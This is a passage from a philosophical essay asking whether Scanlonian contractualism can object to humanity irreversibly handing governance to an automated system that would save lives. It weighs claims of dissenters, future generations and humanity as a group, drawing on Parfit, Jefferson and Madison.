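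There is no obvious way to measure how strong humanity's claim would be. We can compare the woman's death with another person's loss of a vote because both happen to people, and we have some idea what each would mean to them. If humanity's claim gets stronger as more people lose something, we are adding up individual losses again. If its strength has nothing to do with people's losses, we seem to have no reason to think it is stronger than the claim of a chess club that has to disband.

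If groups can complain on their own behalf, humanity would also not be the only group with a claim. A small nation whose neighbours had repeatedly invaded it might be safe for the first time under the system, so it could object to a principle forbidding the handover. A church that expected persecution without the handover could object too. Anyone defending humanity's claim would then have to explain why it should defeat theirs, and could not appeal to humanity's larger membership unless numbers count.

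Most defenders of irreducible group rights would not let humanity's claim outweigh a person's life. Altman and Wellman say that states' rights are morally subordinate to individuals' rights. List and Pettit would limit groups' rights because groups are often much more powerful than individuals. Margalit and Raz think a group's prosperity can justify "considerable cost" to other interests, but that those who would benefit from self-government cannot insist on it at all costs.

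Newman holds that any claim a group makes on its members must serve their interests, and that a person's interests as a member can sometimes matter more than her interests as an individual. That may be true of the footballer whose club drops him for playing badly, but he can find another team. The woman's death could not plausibly be in her interest as a member of humanity.

Jovanović's view makes it easier for humanity's claim to win. But an opponent of the handover who relied on it would have to be willing to let someone die for the good of an entity that would not notice the difference.

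The story of Jane and Jack suggests a better reply to the woman. Because they have the right to make decisions about their children's education, the neighbours' greater expertise is no reason to overrule them, but other reasons could be strong enough. If one of the children were dying and only the neighbours knew how to save her, the neighbours should step in even if her parents objected, but they would not gain the right to bring her up. In the same way, the epidemic might justify letting the system overrule human governments until the epidemic was over, but that is no reason to let the system govern for ever. This reply fails if only a permanent handover could save the woman, just as the parents' right would be in doubt if their child could survive only by living with the neighbours permanently.

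## Consent, dissent and people not yet born

People can usually give up their own claims but not other people's. If humanity voted for the handover, whether the vote made it permissible would depend on who held the claim to self-government. People born afterwards would have had no vote, and most of them would never have existed if the vote had gone the other way.

### A vote of nine to one

Suppose the whole world votes on the handover, and 90 per cent of people choose it, knowing it is irreversible. The other 10 per cent, who vote against it, number about 820 million, more than the population of the United States and the European Union combined.

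If each person holds her own claim to a say in collective decisions, a majority that votes to give up collective self-determination can waive only its own members' claims. Those members can hardly complain of losing a say they agreed to lose, but each dissenter still can. Being outvoted doesn't normally wrong anyone, but people who lose an ordinary vote can try again later, whereas those who lose this one will never again vote on a large decision.

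The strength of a dissenter's complaint depends on what she minds losing. If it is her share of control, the complaint is as slight as it was before the vote. If it is her part in joint self-government, she can point to 820 million people who are still willing to govern with her. Under Morauta's idea of a conditional right, the majority could hand over its own affairs but would have to let the dissenters run theirs. This would be hard to arrange because the dissenters would be scattered across every country and nobody can divide up a decision about nuclear war.

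The two complaints also differ if only one woman votes against the handover. Under strict pairwise comparison, her complaint about her share of control is as strong as it would be if others shared it. She could therefore block a handover that brought everyone else only trivial benefits, which seems too much power for one person. But she would have no complaint about joint self-government, because nobody would be left to govern with her, and she can't demand that the others keep governing for her sake.

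If people hold the claim to self-determination jointly, nobody has a separate part to give up. Two people who own a house together can't sell it unless both sign, and if the claim works the same way, a single refusal would preserve it. But joint claims were attractive partly because no one could make them alone, and a unanimity rule would let one person stop eight billion others from giving up self-government. Defenders of joint claims therefore have reason to let a majority decide, but they must then explain where the majority gets its authority.

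In a letter to Thomas Jefferson in February 1790, James Madison argued that a majority's right to bind a minority came from an agreement people had made for convenience, not from the law of nature. Until they had made that agreement, he wrote, "unanimity was necessary". Humanity has never agreed to settle anything by a world vote. Madison would infer the tacit assent of people born into an existing society unless they expressly dissented. Someone who votes against the handover has dissented from the result, but by voting she may seem to have accepted majority rule. She could answer that not voting would only have helped the other side.

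Alternatively, the joint claim might survive but belong only to the dissenters, with about a tenth of its former strength. If a stake in collective control counts as 1 and an early death as 1,000, the claim would outweigh about 820,000 deaths instead of about eight million.

If humanity itself holds the claim, it can presumably give the claim up, much as a club can vote to dissolve. A member who voted against dissolving the club may regret the result, but she can't go on making claims in its name. Jones, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a common fear that if groups hold corporate rights, their members' separate wills will "simply pass unrecognised" on matters where the group has standing. One could object that humanity has no decision procedure, so a vote to give up the claim would be only a very large opinion poll. But if humanity acquired such a procedure, a valid vote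 would leave nobody able to object on its behalf.

Most people would probably think that 820 million dissenters had a grievance, whatever humanity had decided. Someone who believes in a corporate claim can agree, because the dissenters may also have individual complaints. But once the vote has removed humanity's claim, only those complaints remain, and they seemed too weak to outweigh a life.

### Whether a people can vote away its power to decide

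Running one's own life includes making some choices that can't be undone, such as having a child. A people that could never make such choices would have less control over its future. But in the handover, people would give up the power to decide, and they might later want it back.

Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, compares such changes of mind to those of a patient who revises her instructions about future medical treatment. Her latest instructions take precedence as long as she is lucid and well informed. Gosseries concludes that the latest decisions of the living should likewise prevail over their earlier ones. By this reasoning, if most voters regretted the handover a year later, their regret should count for more than their votes. Gosseries is writing about inherited constitutions, and he allows that a generation may use one to bind itself to particular amendment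 rules. That might justify requiring a delay or a large majority, but a rule that no later majority can ever change goes much further.

Jefferson made a more radical argument about later generations in the September 1789 letter to Madison that began their exchange. He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Jefferson argued that a landowner has no natural right to make his successors pay his debts, because he could then spend several generations' income from the land in his lifetime. He thought the same must be true of a whole society, since its rights are "no more than the sum of the rights of the individuals". He concluded that no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law.

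Jefferson also calculated how long a law could last. He first imagined a generation whose members all came of age on one day and died together 34 years later. In their first year they could bind themselves for 34 years, in their second for 33, and so on. Real generations overlap, so he used the Comte de Buffon's mortality tables to calculate how long it would take for half the adults alive at a given moment to die. He got 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. He considered enforcing a law for longer an act of force, not of right. People live longer now, so the term would be longer too, but a permanent handover would exceed any such term.

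One reply is that later generations are free as long as they can repeal the laws they inherit. Jefferson thought this wasn't enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often prevent a majority from getting its way. After the handover, people wouldn't have even this imperfect power to repeal laws.

Jefferson's argument depends on the kind of reduction that contractualists favour. No individual can bind her successors, and a society has no rights beyond those of its members, so a society can't bind its successors either. Someone who thinks of a people as a single lasting entity can't argue this way. A university that grants a 99-year lease is still bound by it after everyone who signed it has died, because the university still exists. On this point, denying that humanity is anything more than its members gives later people more protection.

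Madison doubted that Jefferson's principle would work. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and factions would form around each revision. He also thought that the dead could fairly leave obligations to the living. A debt that paid for resisting a conquest, for example, benefits many generations, and 19 years may be too short to repay it. He wrote that the burdens the dead leave behind must not exceed the benefits.

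Defenders of the handover could use Madison's standard to argue that later generations might receive far more than they lost if the system ended epidemics and poverty. But the handover is permanent, whereas people who finish repaying a debt can then spend their money as they like. To apply the standard, we would also have to say how much self-government is worth to people who never had it, which is the point in dispute.

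Jefferson's rule doesn't fully meet his own standard. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, points out that people who come of age just after a constitution is re-enacted live under laws they never consented to. Someone who reached voting age a year after the re-enactment would have to wait 18 years for her turn. If her lack of consent is enough to make a law illegitimate, then nearly every law is illegitimate, and the handover is not a special case. A better explanation of what makes the handover special is that she would never get a turn after it.

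### The dead hand of the past

In *Constitutional Handcuffs*, Albert (2017) compares the power to amend a constitution to a key that lets citizens unlock their handcuffs. In the handover, people permanently give up that power. Lovett and Zuehl distinguish the complaint about the "dead hand of the past" from an objection to rule by judges, since citizens could elect their constitutional court and still be bound by the text it had to apply.

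Kolodny would object to an entrenched constitution only for its effects, since it isn't a person and its dead authors have no power over anyone. Those effects may well be bad, because the authors couldn't foresee what later people would need. Lovett and Zuehl's lawmaking algorithm avoids this problem because it responds to current conditions.

Readers who feel no loss in the algorithm's case have little reason to disagree with Kolodny, and ordinary complaints about old constitutions seem to fit his view better. Under the United States Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Critics mostly complain that this gives a voter in Wyoming far more weight than one in California. Few people would mind that an earlier generation wrote the rule if it treated everyone equally and worked well.

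It is also unclear whether the dead can rule anyone. Gosseries argues in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* that a generation can't enforce its laws after its members have died. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) reply that a dead generation can still subject later people to its will if later officials treat the laws they inherit as reasons for action and have the power to enforce them. If they are right, Kolodny may have been too quick to conclude that an entrenched constitution involves no relation of power between people.

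The dead can rule through a constitution only while living officials cooperate. If every judge and police officer stopped enforcing an old constitution, it would have no more force than any other historical document. A system that enforced its own decisions wouldn't need their cooperation, so the people who set it up could control the future more firmly than people who write a constitution can. Kolodny could still say that nobody is inferior to people who no longer exist, but he couldn't add, as he might about a constitution, that the living keep the arrangement going themselves.

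### People who would not otherwise have existed

Someone born after the handover never had a say to lose, but that alone doesn't rule out a complaint. A woman born in a country where women have never voted can object to having no vote, and contractualists can easily explain why. They compare how she would fare under different principles, rather than asking whether her life has got worse. So a person born after the handover might object that she would have had a part in self-government under a principle forbidding the handover.

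But she probably wouldn't have existed without the handover. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. The handover would affect where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. Within a few years, most newborns would be people who wouldn't otherwise have been born, and after a few generations this would probably be true of everyone.

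Parfit raises the non-identity problem against Scanlon with a choice between two energy policies. One, which he calls the selfish policy, is somewhat better for people now but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. The people alive then have lives worth living and would never have existed under the other policy, so the selfish policy is not worse for any of them. The happier people who would have lived under the other policy never exist, so nobody can complain on their behalf. If people may reject a principle only for personal reasons, it seems nobody in the future can reject a principle permitting the selfish policy. Parfit would let people who do exist appeal to impartial reasons instead, but Scanlon's impersonalist restriction rules this out.

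The handover is an even harder case for contractualists, because the people born after it have good lives, not just lives worth living. Within about 120 years, everyone alive at the time of the handover would be dead. If only those people and a few born soon afterwards could complain, a handover that ended after 150 years would be open to the same complaints as one that lasted a million years. This is very hard to accept, since the loss seemed so serious in large part because it was permanent.

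### Complaints from a general position

Contractualists reply that complaints rest on generic reasons, so it doesn't matter which particular people are born. Scanlon considers someone who lives in very bad conditions because of a policy without which she wouldn't have existed. He thinks it isn't obvious that she has no objection, though he says he has no worked-out view. His examples of bad conditions are pollution, higher temperatures and high sea levels. Nobody in the handover case suffers anything like these, so people born after the handover would have to show that having no say is itself a very bad condition.

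Rahul Kumar has developed this reply in more detail. An employer owes an employee whatever anyone in that role can reasonably expect, regardless of who the employee is. If a particular employee doesn't get it, her employer has wronged her. Kumar thinks that people alive now similarly owe certain things to future people, whoever they turn out to be, so if we choose the selfish policy, we wrong each of them.

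Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, argues that the comparison with employees fails because actual employees have the reasons we attribute to their role. The better energy policy would make the future person in general better off, but no actual future person. If the objection belongs to the general description, contractualism is no longer about what we owe to people. If it belongs to an actual person, she is complaining that a policy makes people of her type worse off, but not her, and Martin doubts that this is a complaint on her own behalf.

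Martin gives the example of an official choosing between two programmes for treating a painful disease. Programme A helps its patients more than programme B does, but costs much more. The programmes would admit different people because the patients' medical characteristics differ. Patients in general do better under A, but a patient whom only B could treat has a strong reason to want the official to choose B. It would be odd for her to object to B on behalf of patients in general.

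Kumar could answer that we often have to decide without knowing who will be affected. If the official couldn't tell which patients qualified for which programme, any patient might complain that choosing B put her at greater risk of going without effective treatment. Martin accepts this, because there is an actual patient who, for all the official knows, could end up in either programme. Parfit's future people differ from these patients because each can exist in only one of the two futures. The same is true of most people born after the handover.

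Martin's objections apply only to complaints that compare one possible life with another, and not every complaint does. For example, a girl born into slavery might exist only because the slave trade brought her parents to the same plantation, yet she can obviously complain of being a slave. Suikkanen and R. Jay Wallace defend noncomparative objections of this kind, and Martin thinks they deserve a closer look. Someone born after the handover could object that nobody should have to live without any say in the large decisions that shape their society.

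This seems to be the best reply available to contractualists who want to keep the original rule, but the girl's case is stronger in two ways. She faces a terrible life, while people born after the handover have good ones. She can also complain against the people keeping her enslaved, who could free her tomorrow without changing who she is. Nobody can give self-government back to people born after the handover. They can blame only those who set up the system, who could reply that they gave later generations good lives with one thing missing.

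Whether that reply is adequate depends on how bad it is to have no say. Most people in history had no part in governing their societies, and few of us think their parents wronged them by having them. We do think many of their rulers wronged them, but usually by being cruel or treating them as inferiors. If having no say is a wrong even when rulers do neither, it may be a fairly mild one, and the woman who would die in the epidemic would have a much stronger complaint.

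### A group that outlives its members

Poland lost its independence in 1795 and regained it in 1918. By then everyone who had been alive in 1795 was dead, and probably few of the Poles who celebrated would have existed if the country had stayed independent. Jones mentions the Poles to show that people think of a nation as one entity that lasts through many generations, even when it has no state. On this view, the nation that lost its independence was the same one that regained it. The non-identity problem doesn't arise for the nation, because it would have existed whether or not it lost its independence.

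Contractualists can explain the Polish case without appealing to a lasting nation. The Poles of 1918 wanted to govern themselves, and each of them, like the enslaved girl, could gain what she lacked and remain the same person. But contractualists can't explain the later loss in the handover case this way, because nobody can undo it. If humanity is a lasting entity with standing of its own, its loss continues for as long as the system rules, and a million years of that loss is worse than 150 years.

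A jointly held claim gets its strength from its members' own interests. New members can replace those who die, but if the handover didn't set back the interests of anyone born later, there will be no setbacks to add together once the original members are dead. Only a corporate claim would avoid this problem, because its strength doesn't depend on what happens to the members.

It is hard to believe that humanity could lose something when none of its later members had. Herstein (2009), in *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations*, argues that a generation, meaning everyone alive in a certain period, is no more significant as a group than people who eat tomatoes. A group has interests of its own only if it can do well while its members do badly, or the reverse. A military unit can win a battle and lose most of its soldiers, but when a train breaks down, nothing happens to "the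 passengers" beyond what happens to each passenger. Herstein thinks that nations and religions can matter as groups, and that their lifespans need not match any generation's. Humanity lasts as a nation does, but it includes everyone, as a generation does. To suffer a loss that its later members did not, it would need to be more like the military unit than the passengers.

Even if humanity has interests of its own, treating it as a lasting entity makes it easiest to say that it consented to losing its self-determination, though this view also best explains how the loss could last for ever. Someone who signs a contract at 30 can't escape it at 50 by saying that a younger person signed it. Likewise, if humanity is one entity throughout its history, the humanity that lives under the system is the same one that voted for it. People born a thousand years later would then have no more right to complain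 in humanity's name than the original dissenters had.

The political philosopher Alessandro Ferrara's theory in *Sovereignty Across Generations* might avoid this. According to Pellegrino (2025), Ferrara thinks that a people consists of its past, present and future generations, who all co-author its constitution. Living voters are only one part of the people and "can never be fully sovereign". They may amend the constitution only in ways that all the generations could reasonably accept, and Ferrara presumes that future generations would want as much autonomy as earlier ones had. If humanity were a people in this sense, even a unanimous vote for the handover wouldn't settle the matter, because the voters would be giving away something only partly theirs.

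Pellegrino objects that this theory gives the founders of a constitution more power than later generations have. The founders can start from nothing, while later generations must respect the founders' project, which Pellegrino regards as a kind of domination by the past. Ferrara does allow a departure from that project to become the people's will if later generations go on accepting it. But the handover could then become legitimate simply because people had grown used to it or had no way of rejecting it. *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression* raises the further difficulty that people who don't yet exist can't be genuine parties to a reciprocal agreement.

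Pellegrino suggests that each generation should have full power to remake its constitution as long as it respects the freedom of later generations. This principle would forbid the handover without making anyone obey the founders. It also seems not to need a single entity that lasts through history, since the duty is owed to each generation. But if a later generation is just the people alive at the time, most of them would not have existed without the handover, and contractualists still have to explain how it wronged them.

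## Whether contractualism should change its rule

People born under the system can hardly complain about it, and the people who lose their say when it takes over have complaints that seem too weak to outweigh a life. A contractualist could conclude that the handover would wrong no one if it saved the woman in the epidemic, or could suspect that Scanlon's rule leaves something out. Parfit urged Scanlon to drop both of his restrictions, for reasons unrelated to self-government.

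### Jack and the million others

Parfit's argument against the individualist restriction uses two medical cases. Jack and some other people are 25, and all have conditions that will shorten their lives. In Case One, without treatment, Jack will die at 30 and the others at 70. Doctors can either give Jack 40 more years, so that he too lives to 70, or give each of the others 5 more. Pairwise comparison favours Jack however many others there are. Parfit thinks favouring Jack is too extreme if there are very many others, but fairly plausible if there are eight, twelve, twenty or even more.

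Even where the answer is plausible, Parfit thinks pairwise comparison reaches it for the wrong reason. It favours Jack because 40 years is a much larger benefit than 5. Parfit thinks what matters is that Jack would be much worse off than the others, dying at 30 while they lived to 70. Case Two removes that difference, because everyone will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can either let Jack live to 70 while the others die at 30, or treat everybody so that all of them, including Jack, live to 35.

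Jack loses 35 years if the doctors treat everybody, and each of the others loses only 5 if they treat Jack alone. Pairwise comparison therefore favours Jack, even against a million others who would gain five million years in total. Parfit says this verdict is clearly false. He would prefer the shared treatment even if it helped only six or seven people besides Jack. With seven, both treatments add 40 years in total. With six, the shared treatment adds 35 and treating Jack alone adds 40, so Parfit cares about how fairly the years are distributed as well as how many there are.

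Contractualism supports Parfit's view only if one of the others can reject a principle that lets the doctors treat only Jack. Her own five years are not enough to justify rejecting it. Parfit would let her argue, "speaking on behalf of this group", that she and the others are as badly off as Jack and would together gain more than he would, "in significant amounts of five years per person". Parfit also wants Scanlon to give more weight to what he calls the Contractualist Priority View, on which people have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are. Scanlon is inclined to agree that the strength of a person's reason can depend on how badly off she would otherwise be.

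Parfit thinks this theory would still be a clear alternative to utilitarianism, because it would matter who received the benefits. But Munoz-Dardé (2019), in *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity*, calls dropping the individualist restriction entirely the wrong move, because she thinks insisting on justification to individuals leads to different arguments and sometimes to different policies. Suikkanen writes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the restriction comes from a conviction that morality should protect individuals from being sacrificed for utilitarian aims. Jack might feel he has lost this protection if one person can defeat his claim by citing what a million people would gain.

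### A weaker form of the restriction

Contractualists may be able to agree with Parfit about Case Two without letting anyone object on behalf of a group. In *Counting on Contractualism*, a doctoral thesis listed by Lund University for May 2026, Martin Sjöberg distinguishes a strong individualist restriction from a weak one. He thinks most writers have assumed the strong one, and argues that contractualists should adopt the weak one. He believes the weak restriction can explain how numbers matter when people face equal harms, unequal harms or risks.

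One natural way to distinguish a strong restriction from a weak one is by how each allows other people's reasons to count. A strong restriction allows each complaint to be compared with only one opposing complaint at a time. A weak restriction requires only that a person's ground for rejecting a principle be her own, though whether that ground is sufficient can depend on everyone else's reasons.

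Scanlon's revised account seems to be weak in this sense. He says it is consistent with the restriction that Parfit wanted him to give up, if that restriction is properly understood. He also points out that, surprisingly, the account lets reasons against rejecting a principle add up but not reasons for rejecting it.

On this account, Ruth, one of the million in Case Two, might reasonably reject the principle that lets the doctors treat only Jack. Her reason is the five years she would gain, and Jack's 35 years count against it. But if she rejects the principle, 999,999 other people also gain five years. If ten of their reasons are enough to balance Jack's, nothing is left to oppose Ruth's, so she can reasonably reject the principle, and so can each of the others.

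Ruth never claims the group's five million years as her own. The other people's reasons only make her objection less burdensome. The figure of ten is invented, though, and Scanlon has no general account from which to derive a real one.

If such figures exist, the weak restriction also settles whom the handover would wrong. It would wrong each of the eight billion people who lost their say separately, because each could reject the principle that permitted it. Scanlon accepts that wronging more people is worse, but only in the sense that there are more victims, and humanity would not be a further victim. Parfit's proposal gives the same result in most cases, since the people who speak for a group also stand to lose something. Both proposals therefore have to explain when many small losses can outweigh one large one.

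### What speaking for humanity would allow

The handover resembles Case One more than Case Two. The woman would die young if humanity kept control, while the people who lost their say would otherwise live long and comfortable lives. Parfit's Priority View therefore strengthens her complaint. She is also in a worse position than Jack in Case Two, because he gets five extra years from the treatment that helps everybody, while she gets nothing from self-government if she is dead.

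Giving priority to the worse off reduces the effect of numbers but doesn't remove it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person's stake in collective control counts for 1, an early death counts for 1,000, and priority makes the complaint of someone who would die young ten times stronger. The stakes of eight billion people would still outweigh fewer than 800,000 early deaths. Anyone who refuses to let Jones suffer so that others can watch football should be uneasy about this, unless self-government is very different from watching football.

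Supporters of the handover can also combine people's complaints, and giving priority to the worse off may help their case. Suppose that eight billion people would each lose a stake worth 1, and that the system would improve the lives of the poorest billion by 5 each. The total loss of eight billion exceeds the total gain of five billion. But if poverty makes a person's complaint twice as strong, the complaints of the poorest total ten billion and humanity's objection fails. Parfit's changes would make that objection strongest in a world where people had already dealt with poverty and early death, and where the system could do the least good.

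It is also less clear who can speak for humanity than who can speak for Jack's fellow patients. The patients all want the five years, but some people, including the woman, want the handover. An objector who cited those people's loss of control would be using their interests to support a conclusion they reject.

### Why humanity and not the viewers

If humanity may complain as a group, we need a reason why the people watching football while Jones suffers may not. The Priority View gives Jones's complaint extra weight because he is in agony and the viewers are not. But suppose, as before, that his hour of pain is a thousand times as bad as one viewer's missing part of the match, and that priority multiplies his complaint by ten. The combined complaints of a million viewers would still outweigh his by a hundred to one.

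An exception for self-government would be arbitrary unless it was related to the reason for restricting aggregation. If that reason is to protect people from being sacrificed for a total, a good criterion should explain why the woman in the epidemic has less claim to protection than Jones.

One suggestion is that humanity loses a good that people cannot divide among themselves, whereas each viewer misses her own view of the match. *Group rights and shared interests* points out that stamp collectors also share an interest, so sharing one can't be enough. If Lovett and Zuehl are right that the benefits of self-government reach individuals, each person can already say what she has lost. If they are wrong, and part of the good reaches no individual, a complaint about that part would be about a loss that no one has suffered.

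Indivisibility also has no clear connection with the reason for protecting Jones, so using it as the criterion looks ad hoc. The woman has no more reason to die for something people can only have together than for something they can have separately.

A better suggestion is that people who govern themselves, unlike the football viewers, are doing something together. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group agents and moral status*, argue that individuals have an interest in taking part in successful collective action. They use this to explain why people can owe it to an organisation to keep a promise or show gratitude, although organisations have no right to vote or to life. They developed the idea to solve a different problem, so it was not designed to exclude the viewers.

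Lovett and Riedener's view excludes the fans but includes the television crew. Hundreds of people cooperate to broadcast a World Cup final, and cutting the transmission would spoil their joint work. It would be very strange if they could object to rescuing their colleague when the viewers couldn't. The view also helps humanity's case less than it first appears to. The handover would permanently end people's capacity to govern together, so a claim against it looks more like a claim to continued existence than a claim to have a promise kept. And the interest Lovett and Riedener describe belongs to individuals, who can cite it under Scanlon's original rule. It may make each complaint stronger, but it doesn't explain why the complaints should be added together.

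Scanlon thinks that reasons add up only when they are relevant to the decision in question, and that their relevance depends partly on how the people involved are related. Opponents of the handover could say that each person's stake in governing is obviously relevant to a decision about who will govern. Enjoyment of football, by contrast, is irrelevant to a decision about whether to stop someone's agony.

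The handover is both kinds of decision at once. If we describe it as a choice about how humanity will be governed for ever, people's stake in governing seems relevant and one woman's death seems like one effect among many, but if we describe it as a choice about whether to let her die, the other people seem like viewers who want to keep watching. Scanlon says that relevance is broadly a moral question, and here contractualists have to answer it before they can say whether the handover is wrong.

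Saying that governments have promised their citizens a say would not help much. In one version of the Transmitter Room, viewers have paid the company for an uninterrupted match, and Scanlon thinks Jones's pain cancels the company's obligation to them. The obligation gives viewers a stronger reason, but Scanlon doesn't find it odd that this reason is so easy to cancel, because whether the company owes it to viewers to consider their reasons depends on the decision it faces as well as on how serious those reasons are. A promise of a say in government might also lapse in a deadly emergency, though few people would expect it to lapse permanently.

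The remaining criterion is the size of the claims. Many philosophers accept partial aggregation, which allows smaller claims together to outweigh a larger one only if they are not too much smaller. Parfit's remark about "significant amounts" suggests a similar view. Five years of life might be close enough to 35, but missing a quarter of an hour of football is nowhere near as bad as an hour of electric shocks. *On being justifiable to others* (Bourguignon 2025) reports work by Bourguignon and co-authors arguing that the individualist restriction prevents contractualism from giving plausible results in cases of partial aggregation, and that contractualists might even want to abandon the restriction.

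This criterion is connected to the reason for protecting Jones. It is insulting to tell someone in agony that he must wait because other people are having fun, however many of them there are, and less insulting to tell him that several others would suffer almost as badly. But the criterion counts against humanity if each person loses only a share of control, because the gap between losing one vote in 8.2 billion and losing a life is much larger than the gap between missing football and suffering an hour of pain. It helps humanity only if people lose something substantial, such as a part in joint authorship.

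Suppose taking part in self-government is worth five years of life to each person, and the woman in the epidemic would lose 40 years. Nine people would then together have more to lose than she would. If priority made her complaint ten times stronger, it would take 81 people to outweigh it. A small village would therefore be allowed to let someone die to avoid losing its council for ever. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must either value self-government less or set the limit on aggregation higher, and both changes weaken humanity's claim as well as the village's.

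A person's willingness to give up five years of her own life to go on governing herself with others doesn't settle the matter, and Scanlon's discussion of organ donation suggests why. He thinks someone may have good reason to give up the right to keep her own organs in return for a right to demand other people's, while someone else may have equally good reason to refuse. A principle that everyone must live under has to respect both choices. Likewise, a person who would trade years of her life for self-government can't assume that the woman in the epidemic must make the same trade.

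The criterion of size is therefore the most principled of these, but it has little to do with the fact that humanity is a group. Under this criterion, whether people may add their complaints together depends on how much each of them has to lose.

### Letting impersonal value count

Parfit's other proposal is to drop the impersonalist restriction, so that people could reject a principle because it makes things go worse, even if it is worse for nobody in particular. Scanlon excludes such reasons by definition, because his theory is only about the concern that people owe to other individuals.

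Parfit thinks a definition can't settle the question. If "wrong" only meant "forbidden by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", Scanlon's theory would be trivially true. It becomes interesting as the claim that being forbidden by such a principle makes an act blameworthy and unjustifiable to others, and gives the agent reason for remorse. An outcome's badness might also make an act wrong in these ways.

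Parfit says Scanlon could keep the restriction and allow that an act that is wrong in the contractualist sense is sometimes justified because it stops things from going much worse. On this view, preventing the handover might wrong the woman in the epidemic and still be justified. Parfit would rather drop the restriction. The theory could then explain everything that makes acts wrong, including what is wrong with choices like the selfish energy policy, which leaves future people worse off than others who might have lived instead.

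This would help opponents of the handover with the problem of permanence. If the end of self-government is impersonally bad, its badness doesn't depend on anyone having a complaint, so it can remain bad for a million years even if none of the people born in that time could have existed without it.

However, everything else about those million years would count too. If the system prevents every epidemic and famine that human governments would have failed to prevent, nobody disputes that this makes the world better. An opponent of the handover would have to show that the absence of self-government is bad enough to outweigh these benefits. She would lose the advantage she had under contractualism's original rule, which ignored such totals.

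For Parfit, things go worse if they go in ways that everyone has stronger impartial reasons not to want. So we have to imagine someone with no stake comparing two long futures, a happy one that people do not govern and a somewhat less happy one that they do. Some readers will feel sure that she should prefer the second, and others will think that preference sentimental. It isn't obvious how either group could persuade the other.

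Munoz-Dardé describes a more modest role for impersonal value. On her reading, Scanlon's larger ambition is to derive this part of morality from the ways people justify themselves to one another. A contractualist who had given up that ambition could say that building an industrial park on the slopes of Mount Snowdon, or turning the British Museum into a luxury hotel, is wrong because of what it would destroy. She suggests, partly in jest, that such a contractualist could also recognise the value of "lumpen humanity", the sheer volume of human life. This value would favour saving the larger group when individuals' claims were balanced, but could never override a stronger individual claim.

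The value of humanity governing itself could work in the same way. It might be decisive if the handover offered people small comforts that roughly balanced what each would lose, but it would not justify letting the woman die. This seems a sensible weight to give a value that people find so hard to measure, though it does not resolve the hardest version of the handover case.

Munoz-Dardé also points out that a contractualist who lets in other values directly loses an explanation that Scanlon's account provides. His account explains why unfairness is a personal complaint and the loss of a beautiful mountain is not, since fairness concerns how people justify themselves to each other.

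Someone might try to avoid this drawback by treating the impersonal loss as a personal one. Scanlon distinguishes two senses of a person's good. In the narrow sense, it includes only what benefits her. In the broad sense, it includes everything she has reason to want, such as an end to a famine in a distant country. A living person's good in the broad sense could therefore include humanity governing itself a thousand years from now. But Scanlon allows people to reject a principle only because of how living under it would affect their own lives. If caring about something were enough, anyone could turn any impersonal value she cared about into a personal complaint, and a football fan who cared about the other viewers could cite all their disappointments against Jones.

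### Outside what we owe to each other

A contractualist can also keep both restrictions and say that whatever individuals cannot complain about belongs to another part of morality, as the flooding of the Grand Canyon does. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon allows that it is natural to call such destruction wrong in a broad sense, meaning there is a very serious reason against it. According to an article on the French website Politika, contractualism's limited scope is a sign of its modesty, because the theory covers only the demands that people can legitimately make of each other on their own behalf.

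One clear advantage of this is that people cannot waive a reason that is nobody's claim. If everyone alive voted to flood the canyon, it would be no less valuable, and if everyone voted for the handover, there might still be a serious reason against it. The comparison is imperfect because self-government, unlike the canyon, is worth less, and may be impossible, if nobody wants to govern.

The drawback of placing the loss of self-government outside what people owe to each other is that nobody would be wronged by it. Suikkanen points out that an accident can leave someone just as badly off as a wrong can. The difference lies in how another person reasoned, and whether that reasoning showed the victim the respect she was owed. With respect to this loss, people who lose self-government would be like accident victims. They could be sorry about it, but they would have no ground for resentment and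 nobody would owe them an apology. The people who carried out the handover might have acted badly, as someone who floods a canyon does, but they would not have to answer to anyone who lived under the result.

It would also be hard to say how much the loss mattered. Scanlon has no account of this wider part of morality, though he doubts that utilitarianism is the right one. He treats what people owe to each other as normally overriding, so if the woman could reasonably reject a principle forbidding the handover, her claim would normally defeat a reason of the kind the canyon gives us. The theory allows exceptions, but it doesn't settle whether the end of human self-government would be one.

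It is also odd to put self-government in the same category as canyons and animals. Scanlon treats animals separately because people cannot live with them under principles that each side could justify to the other. People can live with other people in that way, and governing together is one of the main ways they do it. A minister who starts a war or raises a tax owes the public a justification, and the public can tell her that it isn't good enough. After the handover, people would still owe each other justifications in their private lives. But no human being would have made the large decisions, so nobody could be asked to justify them.
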